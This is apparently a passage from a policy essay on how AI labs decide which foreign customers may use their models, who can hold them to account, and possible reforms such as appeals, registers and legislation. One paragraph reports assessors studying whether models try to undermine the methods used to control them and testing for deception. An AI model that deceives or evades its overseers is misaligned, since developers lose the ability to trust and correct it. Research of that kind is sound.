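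A lab's power relative to a state depends on which state it is. The US government can shut down a lab's best product with a letter, but a small country with no lab of its own has no comparable power. Bremmer's description therefore fits labs' relations with Washington poorly, but fits their relations with countries such as Belgium much better. Singh and Reuel write that companies and states often strengthen each other, and this possibility should worry outsiders most. When an American lab and the American government want to exclude the same people, those people have no disagreement between the two to exploit.

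### Foreigners with no vote in either place

Most of the people whom a lab shuts out for reasons of foreign policy are foreigners. Their complaint differs from that of American voters, though critics often conflate the two. An American voter can object that nobody elected Anthropic to conduct foreign policy. Congress would fully meet that objection if it passed the ownership rule as a law. The Singapore hotel would still have its complaint, because its owners elect neither Congress nor Anthropic's board. The hotel would also be worse off, since a law would stop every American lab from serving it.

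Buchanan and Keohane regard it as a deep flaw of democracies in general that their governments are supposed to answer to their own people and not to everyone whose interests they seriously affect. Democracies also tend to be richer than other states, so a rule that requires only their consent may work against the world's poorest people.

Foreigners would have a stronger claim under the view, summarised by Erman and Furendal, that decisions are democratic to the extent that the people affected by them have a say on equal terms, directly or through representatives. The people affected by decisions about access to Mythos are the organisations that wanted it and everyone, in any country, whom criminals might attack with it. Anthropic's choice of partners and the Commerce Department's order both failed this test, and an act of Congress would too.

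Critics doubt that anyone could apply the principle. Buchanan and Keohane point out that there is no worldwide public that debates common problems, and no institution through which it could vote. Letting governments vote on everyone's behalf would be no better. Daugirdas cites the V-Dem Institute's 2024 count of 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, so just over half of the votes would belong to rulers who do not answer to their citizens.

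Equal votes may also be unfair when some people have much more at stake than others. Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that, under the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory, international law made by equal votes would be illegitimate if the stakes were unequal. For example, access to Mythos matters more to a hospital with old software than to a shop that keeps its accounts on paper.

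The hardest objection to the principle that affected people should have a say is that some of them are the threat the restriction guards against. A householder need not consult burglars before fitting a lock, even though the lock affects them. Similarly, the Chinese army has no claim to a say in whether it can use Claude, even though it has a great deal at stake.

This objection holds against the army but not the hotel. The ownership ban treats the two alike and gives the hotel no way to show that it is different. A weaker principle would solve this problem. Anyone seriously harmed by a refusal should get reasons and a chance to show that the lab has misjudged them, and the person who hears their case should not answer only to the lab or to American voters. This would not require a world parliament or give the Chinese government a veto, and it can take account of how much each person stands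 to lose.

Excluded governments often want more power for states. Daugirdas writes that former colonies have guarded their sovereignty since independence and have been wary of private power, including that of charities from rich countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 appeals to the same concern by calling on AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. Giving states more power would help a government bargaining with a lab, but it would do less for an Iranian programmer, whose government does not reliably advocate for people who want uncensored services.

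States could also authorise someone else to decide. Erman and Furendal give the example of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor compliance with the laws of war. They think technology companies are unlikely to receive such authority, because such companies follow market incentives. In their terms, a lab can be an "agent of democracy" if it is open about its decisions and listens to the people affected. It becomes a "democratic agent" only if those people, or bodies that represent them, give it the power to decide.

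## Who can hold a lab to account for refusing access

A lab has no mandate from the people it refuses, but someone able to overrule it could still hold it to account. Directors, trustees, shareholders, regulators and outside assessors all have some influence over labs. Nearly all the influence from outside the company is toward restricting access. Several bodies can make a lab restrict a model, but none is known to have made one serve a foreign customer it had refused.

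### Directors, trustees and shareholders

Anthropic's board could lift the ownership ban at its next meeting, since the directors appoint the chief executive and can overrule him. The hotel in Singapore can't make the board consider lifting it, and no public record shows whether the directors voted on the ban in 2025.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of Anthropic's seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's special shares carry no right to profits and no vote on general shareholder business. So the trustees can replace directors who keep a policy the trustees oppose, but they can't cancel the policy. The trustees also advise management. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who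 designed the arrangement, explains that the company must notify the trustees before certain major actions.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a Washington security think tank and a former chair of the Federal Reserve. A fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A foreign customer might reasonably worry that the trustees are not independent if one of them could move into the company's management. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the trust agreement is secret and the trustees file no public reports. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the trustees have ever discussed access by country.

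Anthropic's legal form looks more promising, but under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duties it creates. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, its stated mission and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". A hotel that has just lost the software that answers its guests is materially affected, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this status doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders. To sue over the balance, shareholders in a listed company need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The hotel's Chinese owner could in theory buy that many and sue, but it would almost certainly lose. The law would protect the directors if their decision was informed, they had no personal interest in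 it, and some sensible person could have approved it.

The public has been able to buy Anthropic's shares since November 2026, but a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Ordinary shareholders may therefore have "little practical influence", according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as also letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

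The filing also gives investors reasons to want more restrictions. According to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns that Washington could forbid it to serve customers linked to China and that Beijing could retaliate. It also warns that failing to keep foreign states away from its models, or seeming to fail, could bring penalties and lost business. Anthropic admits that outsiders have got round its controls and that it has itself reported some compliance failures. A shareholder could sue if such warnings were misleading, but securities law protects people who buy shares, not customers the company turns away.

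OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, a foundation committee can halt a model's release on safety grounds, but this power does not help people who want access. The attorneys general can hold the foundation to its mission of benefiting all of humanity. A programmer in Hong Kong could write to them and argue that this mission covers her, but they would have no duty to take up the complaint. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement before selling shares to the public. Fortune also reported a paper's conclusion that Anthropic had the better structure, even though a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end its trust.

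### Governments and embedded assessors

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using a lab's model, then restored their access by withdrawing the order. It is the only one of these bodies known to have decided by nationality who could use a lab's model. Because the Defense Production Act covers supplies for national defence rather than hotel bookings, the government has no obvious power to make Anthropic serve the hotel.

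Informal pressure would probably work better. Anthropic has told investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A company worried about this would listen if officials asked it to drop a restriction. But officials have little reason to ask on behalf of a Chinese-owned firm, unless China made dropping the restriction part of a trade deal, as it did with the Affiliates Rule.

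The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a lab, test its models and order it to restrict or withdraw a dangerous one. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it can't order a lab to give a hospital in Porto access to a model, and a lab facing heavy fines might leave Europe. White reports that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told MEPs that the Commission's plan for choosing trusted users should improve security without making Europe dependent on frontier models. Avoiding that dependence is sensible because the office can't guarantee access to those models.

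Independent assessors gained a closer view of the labs' decisions in late 2026. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the four organisations will evaluate alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring.

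Two of the assessors have published details of their work, but these do not cover who may use the models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), some researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that they lacked the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

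Assessors could still influence a decision about access, though they couldn't order the lab to do anything. If they found that a withheld model was no more dangerous than one already on sale, the lab would have trouble defending its restriction. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that at most labs an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop a decision. The paper argues that someone should have the power to stop a lab, but an excluded customer needs someone who can make a lab provide access, and that power is even rarer.

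| Body | Who can start the process | What it can order | Known decision on access by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Directors | Any change in company policy | None published |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees | Replacement of most directors | None published |
| Anthropic's shareholders | Holders of 2% or $2 million in shares, for a public-benefit suit | Nothing directly; a court would decide | None |
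| OpenAI Foundation | Its directors; state attorneys general can intervene | Replacement of directors; a halt to a release | None published |
| US government | Officials | A licence requirement or a ban | Yes, the June 2026 order |
| EU AI Office | Officials | Information, tests, restriction or withdrawal | None |
| Embedded assessors | The lab and the assessor, by agreement | Nothing | None; published scopes don't cover it |

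### Laws against refusing too much

A few laws do punish companies for turning people away, but they deal with problems that only partly resemble a lab's.

American antiboycott rules, which the Commerce Department enforces, date from the Arab League's boycott of Israel. They forbid an American company to refuse business in order to support a foreign country's boycott of a country friendly to the United States. A lab that dropped its Israeli customers because Kuwait demanded it would violate these rules. No foreign government asked Anthropic to adopt its ownership rule, so the antiboycott rules don't apply to it. They don't apply to Microsoft's decision about Unit 8200 either, since Microsoft acted under its own terms after a newspaper investigation.

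US authorities have also taken action against employers for reading export controls too broadly. Those controls treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum much like citizens, so an employer that hires only citizens to comply may be breaking a law against hiring discrimination. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after misreading arms-export rules and keeping non-citizens and dual citizens off a project. Honda Aircraft settled a similar case the next year. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it discouraged refugees from applying and refused to hire them, but the department dropped the case in 2025.

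These cases show that a government can penalise overcompliance when the victims have a legal right to equal treatment. The same law would apply to a lab that excluded permanent residents from jobs, but it gives customers no claim. A Chinese citizen living in California might be able to sue under a Reconstruction-era civil-rights statute that gives everyone in the country an equal right to make contracts. Some courts have applied that statute to private companies that discriminate against non-citizens. A company in Singapore couldn't use it, because the statute only protects those within the United States.

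The EU's Blocking Statute comes closer, because it covers customers. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran, which was under American sanctions. Telekom, whose parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States, gave no reason. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may normally end a contract without giving a reason, but that if the evidence suggests it was obeying one of the blocked American laws, it must prove that it was not. The court also told judges to consider how much the company would lose by keeping the customer.

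That reversal of the burden of proof would be very useful to people a lab refuses without explanation. But the statute binds only European companies and people, including a lab's European subsidiaries. It also covers only the American laws on its list, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's ownership rule, which isn't a law.

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese citizens and companies sue anyone who helps carry out a foreign country's discriminatory measures against them. The hotel's parent company would struggle to use it, because Anthropic went beyond what any American measure required. China's *unreliable entity list* fits better, because the commerce ministry can add a foreign company for cutting off Chinese firms in a discriminatory way, whether or not a foreign government was involved. In February 2025 the ministry listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after accusing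 it of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. The main penalty is exclusion from trade and investment in China, which is a much weaker threat to a lab that already refuses to sell there than to a clothing company.

Antitrust law applies mainly when competitors act together. Anthropic can turn the hotel away on its own, but if it agreed with OpenAI and Google that none of them would serve Chinese-owned firms, all three would be taking a serious legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit doesn't concern who may buy a model, but if it succeeded, labs would have to be careful about endorsing each other's restrictions in public.

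Competitors are generally allowed to lobby the government together, so labs that want a common ownership rule take far less legal risk by asking Congress for one than by agreeing on it among themselves. Even if labs jointly refused access, the hotel could do little under American antitrust law, which mostly doesn't cover harm to customers abroad.

### The hotel appeals

Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 70% of the hotel, which pays Anthropic $2,000 a month. One Monday the receptionists can't log in. An email explains that Anthropic has closed the account under its policy on unsupported regions.

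The hotel first fills in Anthropic's form for people who think the company closed their account by mistake. The hotel's ownership isn't in doubt. It wants to argue that the rule is unfair, but the form goes to Anthropic employees whose job is to apply the rule. The form could help if Anthropic had confused two firms with similar names, or in the case of the firm whose Chinese stake comes to 43% or 55% depending on how one counts.

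A contract claim depends on timing. If the hotel signed up after September 2025, it accepted the ownership rule and was breaking it from the first day. If it signed a year's contract in August 2025, its best legal argument is that Anthropic changed the terms partway through. But if the contract, like many for business software, lets the supplier update its policies and limits damages to 12 months' fees, the hotel could win at most $24,000, probably in a California court or arbitration. Its lawyers could easily cost more. Even if it won, it would probably get money rather than a working account.

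Singapore's competition regulator could investigate if Anthropic were abusing a dominant position, but the hotel can buy much the same service from several other companies. The U.S. Commerce Department could confirm that the sale is legal, which Anthropic doesn't dispute. The parent company might find a sympathetic court in Shanghai, but that court would have nothing to seize if Anthropic had no property in China, and an American court might not enforce the judgment.

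The hotel could also ask Singapore's government for help. A trade minister might raise the matter with Anthropic or Washington, but would probably reserve such a request for a more important business, such as a bank or a port. The hotel could otherwise change its owners or its supplier. Selling more than 20% of the hotel to qualify for an email assistant makes no sense, and it might not work, because Anthropic's rule can also cover smaller stakes. A sensible manager would soon sign up with another lab that doesn't ask who owns its customers.

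So the hotel gets a decent practical outcome, but it never gets a hearing. The same sequence would be much worse for a customer with no good substitute, such as a hospital that wanted Mythos in April 2026.

### Reasons, notice and expiry dates

Publishing criteria and reasons is the easiest reform, and the NeurIPS case provides some evidence that it works. The conference published its rule and linked to the tool behind it, so researchers could compare both with the law. Pressure from Chinese societies forced the correction, but their case would have been weaker if the mistake had not been public. Critics can't check OpenAI's country list in the same way. Abiri proposes stable public rules with a log of changes, short letters explaining decisions that have serious consequences, and an impartial review of decisions on a published timetable.

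Giving reasons would have helped most where the rule's wording was vague. If Anthropic defined "control" and explained how it adds up indirect stakes, borderline firms could tell whether the rule excludes them. The hotel would learn nothing, because the rule already clearly excludes it.

Notice would have mattered more to customers who relied on a service. With 30 days' warning, Nayara could have moved its email and copied its data. If Reuters is right about what happened near Kherson, even a day's warning might have let Ukrainian units postpone an advance. But a lab can't give a month's notice to a company it suspects of copying its model, because the company could keep copying during that time. A reasonable rule would require notice unless the lab had specific evidence of misuse or a government order, and would let the customer challenge that evidence afterwards.

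An appeal needs a specific question to resolve, so the hotel should be able to offer safeguards, such as closer monitoring or a limit on which models it may use, and Anthropic should have to explain why these aren't enough. Anthropic could keep the work manageable by charging a fee for appeals or by hearing them only from firms that neither develop AI nor supply security services.

If a restriction had an expiry date, the lab would have to re-examine its evidence before renewing it. Anthropic would probably have renewed the ownership ban in September 2026, when American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. But to renew it honestly, the company would have had to say whether the ban had reduced copying, which outsiders still don't know. Facebook had to replace Trump's indefinite suspension with a fixed term followed by a review, and Anthropic could set a similar term and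 review for its November pause on releasing new models.

### A register of decisions, and what it might reveal

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs record every consequential decision before carrying it out. The record would name the person responsible, the evidence, anyone who objected and what happened afterwards. A supervisor would read all of it and the public would see a summary. They developed the idea for decisions about building and releasing AI, but it also suits decisions to refuse access.

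A register would have been most useful in the Starshield dispute, where SpaceX and the US government each blamed the other. A record made before the slowdown would have shown who ordered it. For Mythos, a register could have shown whether American officials removed anyone from Anthropic's list of 150 organisations. But a voluntary register would probably fail in these cases, since neither SpaceX nor the government wanted to take responsibility. The authors themselves say that a record isn't enough if it can't lead to consequences.

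The most serious objection to disclosure is that it helps adversaries. If Anthropic announced that it counts only stakes above 50%, a Beijing company could buy 49% and appoint friendly directors. If it published the signs it uses to detect distillation, copiers would avoid them.

This is a good argument for keeping detection methods secret but a weaker one for hiding the rules. Large companies with a strong reason to evade a rule can test it by opening accounts through different subsidiaries, as some Chinese firms apparently did with Claude. A small hotel won't do that, so vague rules hurt honest customers more than determined evaders. Anthropic could also publish a clear threshold and still reserve the right to exclude anyone it can show is under hidden control.

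Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a lab withhold sensitive details of a decision for a stated reason and period, but would always require it to disclose that the decision exists. That requirement may be too strict in a few cases. If Ukraine had lost coverage during a secret operation, the Russians could have learned where to look from a public entry. In such cases, the company could notify the customer at once and publish the entry later.

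### An outside reviewer

A reviewer with security clearance could examine evidence that the public can't see. The reviewer would resemble Meta's Oversight Board, but several labs would fund it through a levy so that no single company could close it by withholding money. Customers and governments could bring cases to it. To help the hotel, the reviewer would need the power to order Anthropic to restore an account, or at least to reconsider the case.

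Labs would resist giving outsiders that power over dangerous models, with some justification, because nobody can undo a mistaken release. The reviewer could therefore make binding decisions about ordinary models and only recommendations about the most dangerous ones. Under that arrangement, the European Commission might have received a reasoned answer about Mythos in May 2026, but not necessarily access to the model.

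The reviewer would also have done nothing about the June order, because a panel that labs create can't overrule the Commerce Department.

### Agreed access for allies

Only other governments can bind a government that restricts access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost Fable 5 in June without warning or any remedy under their contracts. It recommends that such countries negotiate guarantees of access. Such an agreement could have required the United States to consult its allies first, or to exempt hospitals and power companies from a sudden cut-off. The lab would also have to sign, because in April and May Anthropic was withholding Mythos from Europe although no government had publicly ordered it to.

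Promises between governments can fail, as the banks that stayed out of Iran in 2016 understood. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want countries to prepare other options, such as sharing computing power with their neighbours and running downloadable models on their own servers. A lab cannot switch off a model that a hospital has already downloaded. In July 2026, however, the best downloadable models were some way behind the strongest closed ones. In a British and American government test, China's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that relying on downloadable models is politically riskier than many people assume. An agreement among allies to protect trusted countries might well exclude firms with Chinese owners, so it might not help the hotel.

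### What legislation could add

The bluntest law would require labs to serve every lawful customer. It would restore the hotel's account, but it would also have required Anthropic to sell Mythos in April 2026 to anyone existing law didn't exclude. Congress could exempt dangerous models, but then most arguments would be about which models count as dangerous.

Congress could instead turn Anthropic's ownership rule into law, which would answer American voters' objection but leave the hotel worse off. A fair version would let the President waive the rule in negotiations and give harmless firms a way to get an exemption.

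A third law would leave labs free to refuse access but regulate how they do it. When a large lab excluded a whole country, or a class of customers defined by nationality or ownership, it would have to give reasons, notify existing customers and the government, and offer an independent appeal. Officials could then object if the refusal interfered with their diplomacy. This law would have improved more cases than the other two, at less risk. It would have given the hotel an appeal and the European Commission an explanation, without forcing Anthropic to release Mythos.

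It would also be easy to evade. The EU's experience with its Blocking Statute suggests that when a law penalises one reason for refusing a customer, companies give another. A lab could say that it lacked computing power or suspected fraud, and a regulator would need to see the lab's internal records to tell whether that was true.

The law would also have to bind the government. Congress could make any emergency letter like the one of 12 June lapse after 30 days unless Commerce published a general rule to replace it. Commerce withdrew the June order within 30 days, but under this law Anthropic would have negotiated knowing that the order would lapse unless Commerce defended a rule in public. Anthropic might then have had to concede less to get its models back.
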